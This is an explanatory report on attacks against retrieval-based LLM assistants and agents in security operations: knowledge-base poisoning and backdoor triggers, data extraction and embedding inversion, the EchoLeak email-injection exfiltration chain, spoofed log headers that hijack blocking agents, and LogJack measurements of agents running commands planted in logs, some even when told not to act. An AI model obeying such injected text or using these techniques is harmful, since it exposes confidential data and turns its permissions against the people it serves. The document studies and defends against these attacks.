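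Language models then made such reports easy to write. The 2023 survey *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* describes a study in which researchers generated fake threat intelligence with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and used it to poison a system that extracts facts from reports. The survey also describes a defence that checks the reputation of threat intelligence before adding it to the system. A 2021 paper cited in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) proposed fighting fakes with provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from.

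PoisonedRAG applied poisoning to retrieval in 2024. For each planted text, a language model writes a short passage that supports the wrong answer, and the attacker puts the target question in front of it. An attacker with a copy of the embedding model can replace the question with text optimised to score even higher in retrieval.

Zou and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from each of three public collections, planting five texts per question. The knowledge base for the first collection, Natural Questions, held 2,681,468 genuine texts. The software retrieved five texts at a time, and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, wrote the answers:

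| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| An instruction to give the wrong answer | 73% | 62% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |
| Optimised text and the false passage | 100% | 97% |

Access to the embedding model made no difference to the success rate, because copying the question already worked so well. On another collection, HotpotQA, the false passage succeeded for all 100 questions even without the copied question, presumably because it covered the right subject closely enough to rank highly.

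The planted texts rarely affected answers to other questions. When the attacker copied the target questions into the planted texts, none of the answers to 1,000 untargeted questions changed. A SOC that checks its assistant with a fixed set of test questions could therefore miss the attack.

The 97% was measured under conditions that favoured the attacker. Five planted texts could fill all five places, so the model often had no genuine text to compare them with. The questions also had short factual answers, unlike most questions in an investigation. Against an agent that could search repeatedly, the attack succeeded 52–72% of the time, depending on the collection. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later restricted the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than existing attacks.

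### AgentPoison and hidden triggers

Some agents retrieve examples of earlier tasks and imitate them. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) planted examples that lead the agent to take a harmful action only when the user's request contains a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the agent works almost normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem.

The attacker searches for a trigger that minimises

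L_uni + λ · L_cpt

L_uni is the negative of the average distance between requests containing the trigger and the centres of groups of ordinary requests, so minimising it moves triggered requests away from ordinary ones. L_cpt is the average distance between triggered requests and their own mean, so minimising it packs them together. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. The planted examples contain the same trigger and end up in the same small region, so the system retrieves them for triggered requests. Further conditions keep the trigger readable and favour triggers that produce the harmful action.

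Chen and colleagues tested agents for driving, answering questions and managing health records. When a request contained the trigger, every retrieved example was poisoned in 81.2% of cases on average, and the intended harm followed in 62.6%. The abstract's claim of an average success rate above 80% therefore matches the retrieval rate but not the rate of harm. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1% on average.

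Even the 62.6% may be too high. In one test of the health-records agent, the model chose the harmful action in only 7.7% of the cases where retrieval succeeded, yet the study counted a harmful outcome in 68.9% of cases. The study doesn't report how often the same outcome occurred without an attack, so some of the harmful outcomes may have been ordinary failures.

In a SOC, the attacker would have to get the trigger into the tool's search query. This might be possible if the software copies a log field into the query, but the study didn't test it. The attacker also needs an embedding model to find the trigger, although triggers found with one model often worked on others.

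An attacker can sometimes poison an agent's memory without having permission to write to it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) studies poison that arrives in a tool's result. When the session ends, the agent's software saves parts of the session record to memory. Those parts may include the poison, which the software may then retrieve for a later task. A SOC's past cases carry a similar risk.

### One false write-up among 8,651

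Park and colleagues ran the most relevant tests for security teams in *Poisoned Playbooks*. Their agent searches 8,651 security write-ups by keyword and similarity, then uses what it finds to attack a vulnerable system. For each target, the researchers wrote one false document, which usually misstated how outside software behaves. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's plan depended on a claim that appeared only in the false document.

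The targets included 11 hacking exercises, mostly from a platform whose challenges have few English write-ups, and 11 real vulnerabilities. The main tests used Claude Opus 4 and the newer Opus 4.6. The researchers also ran selected exercises on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

In some runs, the model received the false document directly, along with the exercise's source code. In others, the agent searched a copy of the knowledge base where the document had been planted. The document often ranked at or near the top of the search results, so when the attack failed, it was usually because the model had rejected the claim. In one exercise, for example, the agent found source code that contradicted the document.

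All the models accepted false claims when no competing document was available. Claude did so in all five of its exercises in this comparison, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini in all nine of theirs. In these exercises, the agent sometimes dismissed a real flaw, sometimes pursued a route that didn't exist, and sometimes found the right flaw but tried to exploit it the wrong way.

To explain why some claims succeeded and others failed, Park and colleagues sort them by the evidence available to refute them:

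| Level | What can refute the claim | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code-verifiable | Source code or settings that the agent can read | The model rejects it |
| 2. Knowledge-verifiable | Facts the model learned in training | Newer models may reject it |
| 3. Runtime-dependent | Neither of these | The model accepts it |

A SOC's agent can use the company's device register to check a claim about which software version a server runs. It may know from training that a claim about a famous old flaw is false. But if a write-up claims that last week's update to a library blocks an attack, the agent may have no way to check this without testing the library.

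The real vulnerabilities followed this pattern. Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three well-documented ones, in Jenkins, Log4j and Spring. It accepted the false claims about seven of eight vulnerabilities published after its training data ended, including flaws in SharePoint, OpenSSL and Oracle's business software. The exception was a flaw in the Redis database. An earlier model had accepted the false claim about that flaw, but Opus 4.6 rejected it and cited details of how Redis isolates scripts.

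Newer models may have been trained on enough information to reject the other seven claims as well. But their training data won't cover vulnerabilities published later, which are the ones an analyst is most likely to look up.

### How far the explanation holds

If documentation made no difference, a split this uneven (none of three versus seven of eight) would occur by chance only about once in 40 times. But the two groups also differ in products and in the details of the false claims. Testing the same vulnerability with claims from different levels would have separated these influences, but the researchers didn't do this.

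The levels also partly depend on the results they are meant to explain. For the real vulnerabilities, Park and colleagues assigned levels using both the available evidence and whether the model had accepted the claim, so it is unsurprising that models accept level 3 claims. The boundary between levels can also be unclear. The researchers list one exercise's false claim as runtime-dependent, but the agent rejected it in a full run because the source code contradicted it. In a fairer test, independent reviewers would assign the levels before any model read the claims.

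The researchers also removed correct write-ups from the knowledge base "when needed" so that nothing contradicted the false one. This setup is realistic for a newly published vulnerability but probably overstates the risk for older ones. Adoption fell when some competing evidence was available, but the paper gives no rates for that case.

Finally, the agents in these tests were attackers, whereas a threat hunter uses the same kind of write-up for a different purpose and may have better evidence. If a hunter reads that nobody can exploit a flaw, but sees in the logs that the affected server started a command shell right after a suspicious request, the hunter has good reason to distrust the write-up.

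Logs are less helpful against a false claim about what an attack leaves behind. Suppose an attacker plants a false report that intruders who use the flaw always create a particular file. The agent searches 400 servers for the file, finds nothing and reports no intrusion. A control query would confirm that the search works, but wouldn't show that the agent was looking for the wrong thing. Models may well accept such claims as readily as they did in the attack exercises, but this study doesn't measure that.

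### Asking the model to check, and adding sources

Park and colleagues tried prompting the agent to separate claims it can verify from claims it can't. In five exercises with level 3 claims, adoption fell from 100% to zero or nearly zero. The agent marked the claims as unverified and went back to the source code.

This worked because the agent could rely on source code instead. For a new flaw in a closed commercial product, it may have no other evidence, and labelling a claim "unverified" doesn't give it the right answer. The study doesn't report how often the prompt made the agent set aside true claims. Early reports of real attacks are often as hard to verify as false ones, so a very cautious agent could lose much of the benefit of reading them.

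Retrieving several sources also reduced adoption when a correct document was available. It failed when there wasn't one, because a wider search only returned more weak evidence. The researchers note that an attacker could also publish several false write-ups that agree with each other, but they didn't test this.

### Poisoned traffic records

A knowledge base can also hold examples that help a model classify new events. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a detector that compares each network connection with 2,000 labelled records and retrieves the five most similar. Mistral-7B, a small open model, then decides whether the connection is harmless or belongs to one of nine types of attack.

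The researchers poisoned the system by copying records of attacks and changing the copies' labels to "benign" while leaving their vectors unchanged. When a new attack occurs, the system retrieves the false records because they describe similar traffic.

The main defence compares each record's label with its vector. It calculates the average vector for each type of traffic and checks which average is nearest. If a record labelled "benign" lies closest to the average for denial-of-service attacks, the software moves it down the ranking. The table shows the detector's macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the ten types, on 499 connections:

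| Planted records, as a share of the knowledge base | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

At poisoning levels of 10% and above, the detector did worse with the defence than without it. At 30%, it kept 57% of its clean score with the defence and 62% without it, though Apurba and colleagues describe the 57% as a recovery. They suggest that moving suspicious records down the list also displaced useful ones. A simpler filter that removed records outright did even worse.

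The detector was also weak before anyone attacked it. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scored 0.678 on the same connections. In a separate test with 200 connections, the five retrieved records included a record of the correct type only 19% of the time. Picking five at random would have done so about 41% of the time, since the knowledge base held equal numbers of each type. Results from a system with retrieval this poor are weak evidence of how poisoning would affect a good one.

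Planting only one or two records had no measurable effect. The researchers attribute this to the genuine records retrieved alongside them, but the 499 test connections may also have rarely matched the planted records. An attacker who wants to hide one particular intrusion would plant records that match it, and the effect could easily be hidden in an average over ten types of traffic.

The same study tested records containing injected instructions. One injected record among five changed the verdict in 0.6–2.4% of cases, compared with 35–55% when the injected record was retrieved alone. The defence only reorders records, so it couldn't help when there was just one. Retrieving several records gave some protection in this test, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them.

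### A poisoned rule base

Internal collections are harder for outsiders to reach, but a single false entry may be enough to poison a small one. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that controls simulated military drones and robots. For each command, the system retrieves three of 60 rules about workflow, engagement and the machines' capabilities. A SOC's playbooks are a similar kind of collection, although the rules in this study aren't detection rules.

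The attacker in this study can write to the rule base and knows the embedding model, but doesn't know which commands people will give. The attacker therefore collects many likely commands and writes a rule with words that occur in most of them, which tries to bring the rule's vector close to the average of the commands' vectors. One such rule ranked in the top three for 17 of 20 commands. With five planted rules, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were false.

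In these figures, a command counts as compromised if a planted rule reached the model, even if the model's decision did not change. The effect on decisions could be smaller, particularly if the model also received a genuine rule that contradicted the false one.

The defence combines two detectors and removes any rule that either one flags. The first learns which region the genuine rules' vectors occupy and flags rules outside it. The second measures each rule's distance to the nearest genuine rule in each of the three categories, and flags the rule if the spread between the largest and smallest distances is below 0.17. A genuine rule with distances of 0.10, 0.32 and 0.38 would have a spread of 0.28 and pass this check. A planted rule that mixes vocabulary from all three categories might have distances of 0.22, 0.25 and 0.30, and would be flagged because its spread is 0.08.

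The two detectors found all 24 planted rules without flagging any of the 60 genuine ones, and added about 7 milliseconds per command. But Solanki and colleagues set the 0.17 threshold in the gap between these same genuine and planted rules, so the perfect score partly reflects the test data. An attacker could try to avoid the second detector by writing a rule in the style of a single category. The first detector might still catch it, but the researchers haven't tested such attacks.

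A SOC could protect a collection this small more simply by storing a hash of every approved playbook and rejecting any text that doesn't match. The researchers used a similar check to decide whether each test had succeeded, comparing the retrieved rules with a verified copy of the rule base. Checking hashes catches every unapproved addition or edit regardless of its wording, provided the attacker can't change the list of hashes. It wouldn't stop a false rule that someone had approved by mistake.

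### Filters for public documents

Public threat intelligence changes too quickly for a fixed list of approved texts, so defenders have tried to recognise planted documents in other ways. Zou and colleagues tested several general methods against PoisonedRAG:

- Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because a language model had written each false passage differently.
- Flagging unnatural text worked poorly, because the passages were fluent. Catching most of them would have meant flagging many genuine texts as well.
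- Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions.
- Retrieving 50 texts instead of five weakened the attack, but it still succeeded for 41% of the HotpotQA questions, even though only about a tenth of the retrieved texts were false.

Rewording the question may help even less in security, since most versions of a question about a vulnerability will contain the same CVE number. Retrieving more texts also takes more computation, and a determined attacker can fill the extra places with more poisoned texts.

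Another approach, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, so a single false document can affect only one of them. Solanki and colleagues note that this relies on genuine documents outnumbering false ones, which is a reasonable assumption for a widely documented flaw like the one in Log4j but not for a newly published one.

All these filters check a document's wording, its vector or its agreement with other documents, none of which can establish whether a carefully written claim about new software is true. The document's source gives the team separate evidence, because an attacker can imitate the style of a vendor's advisory more easily than they can fake where it came from.

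### Fresh sources and vetted ones

The strictest option is to retrieve only from vetted sources, such as vendors, government agencies and the team's own documents. This probably excludes little useful information about old, well-known vulnerabilities, but for new ones, the team could miss the first reports of an attack already under way. Vetted sources can also be wrong or out of date, and an attacker may compromise an account that publishes to them.

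A SOC can require different levels of evidence for different uses of a document. A false report that leads an agent to hunt for a nonexistent attack wastes some of the team's time, but one that persuades the agent that a real attack is harmless may leave the intruder undetected. It therefore makes sense to let an unvetted report start a hunt, but to require a vetted source or local evidence before using the report to close an alert, postpone an update, block an address or disconnect a server.

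This also leaves less to check. If only six of the 130 or so vulnerabilities published in a day affect software the company uses, ten-minute checks on those six take an hour. The checker should trace each claim to its origin, because several articles may repeat the same blog post.

Even with this rule, an attacker can waste the team's time with false reports of danger, and enough of them could draw attention away from a real intrusion. The rule also delays some true reassurances until they are confirmed. The team can limit the damage from mistakes by recording which documents supported each closed alert. If a document later proves false, the team can search for the alerts that relied on it and review them again.

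## Data leaks and denial of service in the retrieval system

A SOC's knowledge base usually holds network diagrams, lists of unpatched flaws, and incident reports that explain how earlier attackers got in. Tickets can be even more useful to an intruder, because an engineer trying to restore a service may paste in a configuration file that still contains the database password. When the software indexes the ticket, the password becomes searchable.

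Data can leak from the document collection in four main ways. The search may return documents the user isn't allowed to read, an attacker may extract text with well-chosen questions, the answers may reveal whether a document is in the collection, or someone may reconstruct text from stolen vectors. Most measurements come from general RAG systems, so the rates may be quite different for a security tool.

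### A search that ignores permissions

The simplest leak requires only an ordinary account and an ordinary question. Suppose a help-desk worker asks why a server was offline last week. The best match may be a confidential report on an intrusion, and a similarity score doesn't reflect who may read it. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define a secure search as one that returns only

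{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here *D* is the set of documents, *q* the question, *u* the user and θ the minimum relevance. *P* is the policy that permits or denies access. A plain similarity search applies only the first condition.

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested a system shared by several customers, like one a company running SOCs for many clients might use. The search leaked another customer's data in 98–100% of their probes without the second condition, and in none with it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, cites another test in which only 0.2% of queries leaked data before the database enforced permissions, and none of 1,000 did afterwards. The leak rates without protection differ so much that they probably depend heavily on which questions the testers asked.

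When the system checks permissions also matters. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which software that checked permissions only after fetching the top results exposed restricted text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing consider late filtering safe as long as it finishes before the model receives any text. Both can be right if the 86.1% includes queries where the search fetched restricted text but the model never received it. Late filtering still makes answers worse, because if four of the top five texts are restricted, the model has only one to work from.

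Checking permissions correctly doesn't protect a document that has the wrong access label. If everyone in the IT department may read ordinary tickets, the system will show all of them the pasted password. For group conversations, *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes checking every participant's permissions before the model receives a text. Otherwise, when the model answers a senior analyst's question in an incident channel, it could reveal a confidential report to an outside contractor.

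Permission controls can also fail without an attacker. According to Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026), Microsoft identified a bug on 21 January 2026 that let its Copilot Chat assistant summarise emails labelled confidential. The affected companies had rules to prevent this. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug exposed the Sent and Drafts folders but apparently not the inbox, and that a fix followed in February. Checking the settings wouldn't have revealed the problem, but asking the assistant about a labelled test email might have.

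### Questions that draw out stored text

Working permission checks don't help much if an intruder has stolen an analyst's account. Researchers usually assume, as *LeakDojo* (2026) does, that the attacker can only send a limited number of questions and read the answers, without knowing how the system works. Each answer draws on a few documents, so the attacker needs questions that keep retrieving new documents.

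Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six such attacks on medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter text and facts about Pokémon. In most of the attacks, each question has two parts. One steers the search towards certain documents, and the other tells the model to repeat whatever it has received. The researchers measured the first part with

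retrieval score = different target documents retrieved / all documents retrieved, counting repeats

The score measures how efficiently the attacker searches, not how much of the collection leaks. If an attacker asks 200 questions and each retrieves three documents, a score of 60.9% means the 600 results include about 365 different documents. That would be 28% of a collection of 1,300 documents, but less than 0.1% of a collection of 500,000.

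| Attack | How it steers the search | No defence | With a similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | A model writes random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | Software strings random tokens together | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random vectors | Software builds text to match the vectors of unrelated sentences | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Software builds text whose vector is far from everything already extracted | 60.9% | 24.0% |
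| CopyBreak | A model alternates between new subjects and text that might adjoin an extracted passage | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | A model asks natural questions about related subjects | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The threshold discards any result that isn't similar enough to the question. It works well against DGEA, whose odd strings don't closely resemble any real document. DGEA's score also drops sharply when its embedding model differs from the target's. IKEA's questions resemble ordinary ones, so most of their results pass the threshold. IKEA's score rises, probably because the threshold removes repeated results, which shrinks the score's denominator. Thresholds of 0.5 or more stopped nearly all the attacks, but they also made the search miss many documents that genuine users needed.

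Qi and colleagues also had a model screen the questions, which blocked most attacks that used open requests for copied text. It didn't stop IKEA, which uses no such requests. How well screening works can also depend on the language. Liu and colleagues cite a screen that blocked extraction attempts in English but let data leak in 7.5% of cases in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

IKEA is stealthy, but it extracts paraphrases instead of copies. On a Chinese medical collection, its answers scored 0.23 out of 100 for overlap with the stored wording, while the random-token attack scored 60.71. Instructing the model to summarise also reduced copying in the other attacks. On a Vietnamese collection, it cut the random-token attack's overlap from 100 to 4.17.

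But an intruder can often use a paraphrase. Liu and colleagues tested this with 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. Their filter removed passages that matched a protected document, which eliminated all copied runs of 20 tokens. An attacker with three questions, each adapted to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The sample was small, and the plausible range is 37–61%. In a SOC, one such fact would be the names of the two directory servers that don't send logs to the SIEM. An intruder needs the exact text of a password, but a filter for long copied passages might miss a string that short.

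These defences would also hinder a SOC's work. Analysts need exact hashes and log lines, which a summary may leave out. An analyst and an intruder could both be expected to ask "Which servers still have this flaw?", so screening the query's text alone can't tell the two apart.

Published success rates for defences deserve some scepticism. Of the 118 papers in Liu's survey, 108 reported that their defence improved protection, but 51 allowed the attacker only one question, and 11 let the attacker ask several questions and adapt them to earlier answers. Most researchers also tested their own defences.

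The way a team stores its knowledge also affects how much an attacker can extract. Qi and colleagues found that attacks extracted more private information per token when the software stored short statements linking two things, such as a person and an illness, than when it stored ordinary text. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that leaks from such collections grew as the number of questions rose from 50 to 250. A SOC that uses this form to record which accounts can reach which servers may let an intruder learn more from each question. Splitting text into fixed-length chunks, however, made extraction less efficient than storing whole documents.

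### Finding out whether a document is present

In membership inference, an attacker who has access to the assistant and already knows a document's contents asks about details that appear only in that document. Specific, correct answers suggest that the knowledge base contains the document.

Liu and colleagues cite one test in which the attacker was right 70.22% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding randomness to the way the software grouped documents reduced this to 53.60%, and the system's accuracy on its normal task fell by 2.6%. Xu and colleagues note that privacy controls commonly make a system slower, less useful or worse at retrieval.

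A 70% success rate may not tell an intruder much. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the SOC has a report on their malware, and that their test is right 70% of the time whether or not the report is there. After a positive result, the probability is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 21%

That may worry a cautious intruder, but it is far from proof. The test is even weaker if several documents contain the same details, or if the model learned them in training, because the assistant could then answer correctly without the document. The test should work best for internal reports, which a SOC also most wants to keep secret.

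### Reconstructing text from vectors

In embedding inversion, an attacker trains a model to turn stored vectors back into text. The attacker needs a copy of the vectors, for example from a stolen backup or a compromised hosting company. Vec2Text, a well-known program for this, drafts a text, embeds it and revises the draft to bring its vector closer to the stolen one.

Many systems store the original text beside each vector, so a thief can read it directly. Inversion matters when a company has encrypted or removed the text but left the vectors readable, perhaps believing that a list of numbers is harmless. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, text reconstructed with Vec2Text scored 83 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences. After the researchers encrypted the vectors in a way that still allowed searching, the score fell to 12.

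The attack can fail on specialised language. In another study from the survey, a ready-made inversion program recovered almost nothing from unprotected clinical notes, with an overlap score of 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Security tickets are also full of unusual strings, and similar network addresses can have almost the same vector, so exact addresses and passwords are probably harder to recover than the general subject of a ticket. An attacker who trained the program on security text might do better, so a low score for a ready-made program isn't good evidence that the vectors are safe.

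Deleting a document may not protect its contents. Some indexes only mark a vector as deleted, and an attacker can still invert it to recover text until the software rebuilds the index. A team that finds a password in a ticket should therefore change the password as well as delete the ticket.

### EchoLeak: a leak that started with an email

EchoLeak required neither an account nor a copy of the index. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, and Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explain how it worked:

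1. The attacker sends an employee a long email with sections on many workplace subjects, so that at least one chunk is likely to match a future question. The instructions appear to address the employee and never mention an AI, which gets them past Microsoft's injection filter.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about one of these subjects. The search returns part of the email, and the model's context also contains internal information.
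3. The model follows the email's instructions. It selects the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser automatically tries to load the image, which sends the address and the secret in it to the attacker. Microsoft had safeguards against outside links and images, but the researchers found a link format that the filter missed and an approved Microsoft service that would pass the request on.

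The researchers called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, and Ravia gives no figure for how often that happened. The attack could reveal anything in the model's context, including the chat history and retrieved files, but not the whole mailbox at once.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. It published an advisory on 11 June and said it knew of no attacks on customers. "Real-world" in the subtitle of Reddy and Gujral's paper refers to a working attack on a product in use, not a known theft. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

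*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, that began with an email, as EchoLeak did, but required the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed it that July. ShadowLeak, which researchers reported in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a user's Gmail account. The agent sent the stolen data from the service's own servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace in its telemetry. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there was no evidence of public victims.

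None of these cases involved a security tool, but the same conditions are often present in a SOC assistant. It reads text from outsiders, has confidential records in its context and may have a way to send data out, such as images in a summary or a lookup tool. If injected text causes an agent to look up a domain name containing a secret, the lookup itself could reveal the secret to whoever runs that domain.

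### Documents that block an answer

An attacker may also benefit if the assistant gives no answer. A blocking document has to rank among the top *k* results, just like a poisoned one, but it doesn't need to make a believable false claim. It could contain text that triggers a safety refusal, like the malicious package that Claude's safeguards refused to analyse in Cohen's tests. It could also claim that no reliable information exists yet, or take the place of a useful document in the results.

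The PoisonedRAG experiments suggest that an attacker who wants to block answers can easily keep genuine documents from reaching the model. Planted texts that contained only the target question rarely produced the chosen wrong answer, but they took all five places in the search results, so the model received no genuine documents. The experiments don't show how often the model failed to answer, because it may have known some answers from training.

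*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi et al., 2026) considers this stage of the pipeline underexplored. Besides displacement, it points to the order of the texts and to truncation, in which the software cuts off whatever doesn't fit in the context window. The PoisonedRAG results come from general questions, so they don't establish how often blocking would work on a security tool. Like poisoning, blocking would probably do the most harm just after a new flaw becomes public. A missing answer is easier to notice than a false one, provided the software doesn't treat it as a sign that there is no threat.

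### Floods of events

Attackers can also push evidence out of log search results. Suppose a search tool returns only the newest 1,000 matching records, and an intruder breaks into a website and then sends it 5,000 meaningless requests from the same address. An agent that searches for that address will receive only the meaningless requests. A query that counts the requests by type would still include the break-in, because the SIEM counts the requests before it limits the results.

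A flood can use up money as well. The agent's software typically sends the whole context to the model again at every step, so the cost grows faster than the number of steps. If each of *n* steps processes *s* more tokens than the last, starting from *s*, the total is

tokens = s × n(n + 1) / 2

The following example rests on these assumptions:

- Each investigation takes ten steps, and *s* is 4,000 tokens.
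- Input costs $1.25 per million tokens, the price that Muzammil's team listed for GPT-5. The example ignores the cost of output and any discount for repeated text.
- The SOC normally investigates 10,000 alerts a day and has a daily limit of $4,000.
- The attacker sends 40,000 web requests, and each one raises an alert.

One investigation uses 220,000 tokens and costs about $0.28. The SOC normally spends $2,750 a day, and the flood would add $11,000. The attacker pays almost nothing to send 40,000 web requests. If they also fill the log fields with enough text to raise *s* to 20,000 tokens, each investigation costs five times as much.

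The spending limit prevents the large bill, but it covers only about 14,500 investigations. If the flood starts at midnight at ten requests a second and the software handles alerts in order of arrival, the money runs out at around 00:24, and the agent does not investigate the 03:12 login.

Without a spending limit, the flood adds to the analysts' work. If the model wrongly flags 5% of the 40,000 alerts, the same rate as in the earlier example with 10,000 alerts, the analysts have another 2,000 to read. At ten minutes each, that takes about 42 eight-hour shifts, on top of the usual eleven. The actual rate is probably higher, because the attacker's requests have to look hostile enough to raise alerts.

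The attack depends on the software treating every alert as a separate case. If the requests come from 50 addresses and the software opens one case per address, the 40,000 alerts become 50 investigations, which cost about $14 in total. An attacker with thousands of hijacked computers could get around this grouping. Grouping can also hide an intrusion, because an agent that examines only a few alerts from each case may miss the alert for the request that succeeded.

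## Hijacking agents that can run commands

Some SOC agents can block addresses, disconnect machines, disable accounts or run shell commands. If an attacker plants text that misleads the model, the agent uses its permissions to act on the wrong conclusion, so the attacker gets some use of those permissions without stealing a password. Security specialists call a program that outsiders can misuse this way a confused deputy.

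The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on which commands it can run. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a test network in which defending agents can run two prepared commands through Wazuh, a security monitoring system. One powers off a machine, and the other adds firewall rules that cut a machine off from other parts of the network. The only argument either command takes is the machine's identifier. An attacker who hijacked such an agent could cause outages but couldn't use these commands to install a backdoor. An agent with a general shell can do anything its account is allowed to do, including download and run the attacker's program.

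An agent limited to a short list of commands can still cause serious harm. Addington, who designed the Agent-Lock limits for SOC agents, gives the example of an agent isolating a domain controller, a directory server on a Windows network. Disconnecting it could stop employees throughout the company from signing in.

### From a false log entry to an authorised block

Suppose an online shop relies on a payment company that confirms each purchase from the address 198.51.100.20. The shop's SOC has an agent that can add addresses to the firewall's block list. An attacker with no account could stop the shop's sales as follows (the example is invented):

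1. The attacker sends the shop requests that contain database commands. The break-in doesn't have to succeed, because its purpose is to raise an alert that starts the agent.
2. Each request has a header that claims to give the original sender's address. Proxies, which forward traffic for other computers, use this header honestly, but any visitor can fill it in. The attacker enters the payment company's address, and the web server logs it beside the real one.
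3. The agent reads both addresses and concludes that the payment company is attacking the shop through a proxy.
4. The agent requests a block on 198.51.100.20. The software confirms that the agent may block addresses, and the firewall adds the rule.
5. The payment company's confirmations no longer arrive, so the shop can't complete its sales.

Every permission check works correctly, and the firewall records the change under the SOC's own account. In LevelBlue's demonstrations, a false source address only got into a summary, where an analyst could still compare it with the real one. When an agent can run commands, the block may take effect before anyone looks.

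An ordinary script that trusted the same header would make the same mistake. A language model adds to the risk because any free text in the log, not just one known field, may influence which address it chooses.

Comparing sources before acting can help. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes checking whether logs, performance measurements and records of requests agree, but cautions that they can agree and still be wrong. In the shop's case, the firewall's connection records would show no hostile traffic from the payment company, which should be enough to prevent the block.

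### LogJack: commands planted in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often models run commands that an attacker has planted in logs. It tested debugging agents, which read a cloud system's error logs, work out why a service failed and run commands to fix it. These agents had much broader tools than many security products would allow, and the study didn't test any product in commercial use. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate for a typical SOC.

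An attacker can put text into these logs by entering input that causes an application error, because the error message often repeats the input. Shah wrote 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls for five kinds of cloud record, including application logs and software build output. Shah worded some attacks as explicit system overrides and others as repair procedures with invented reference numbers, and split some commands over several lines. The attacks were designed to make the agent grant extra permissions, steal data, change settings, create resources or run the attacker's code.

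Eight models tried each case five times, giving 160 attack trials per model for each version of the instructions. The standard instructions told the agent it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. A second version told it to report its findings and not to execute any fixes, although the tools were still available. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran.

| Model | Ran the attacker's exact command | Ran any dangerous command | Exact command, when told not to fix anything | Dangerous command on harmless controls |
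|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The first column counts a trial only if the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. This probably understates the attacker's influence. In one case, Gemini identified a command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Shah identified dangerous commands by searching for typical patterns and didn't validate this method, so the second and last columns may contain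 errors.

Six of the attacks tried to run the attacker's own code, which could give the attacker control of the machine. Llama and Gemini each complied in 29 of 30 trials and GPT-4o in 22, while neither Claude model did. A third version of the instructions, which told the agent to execute fixes directly, raised GPT-4o's count to 28 but lowered Llama's to 19. Pushing an agent to act doesn't seem to affect all models the same way.

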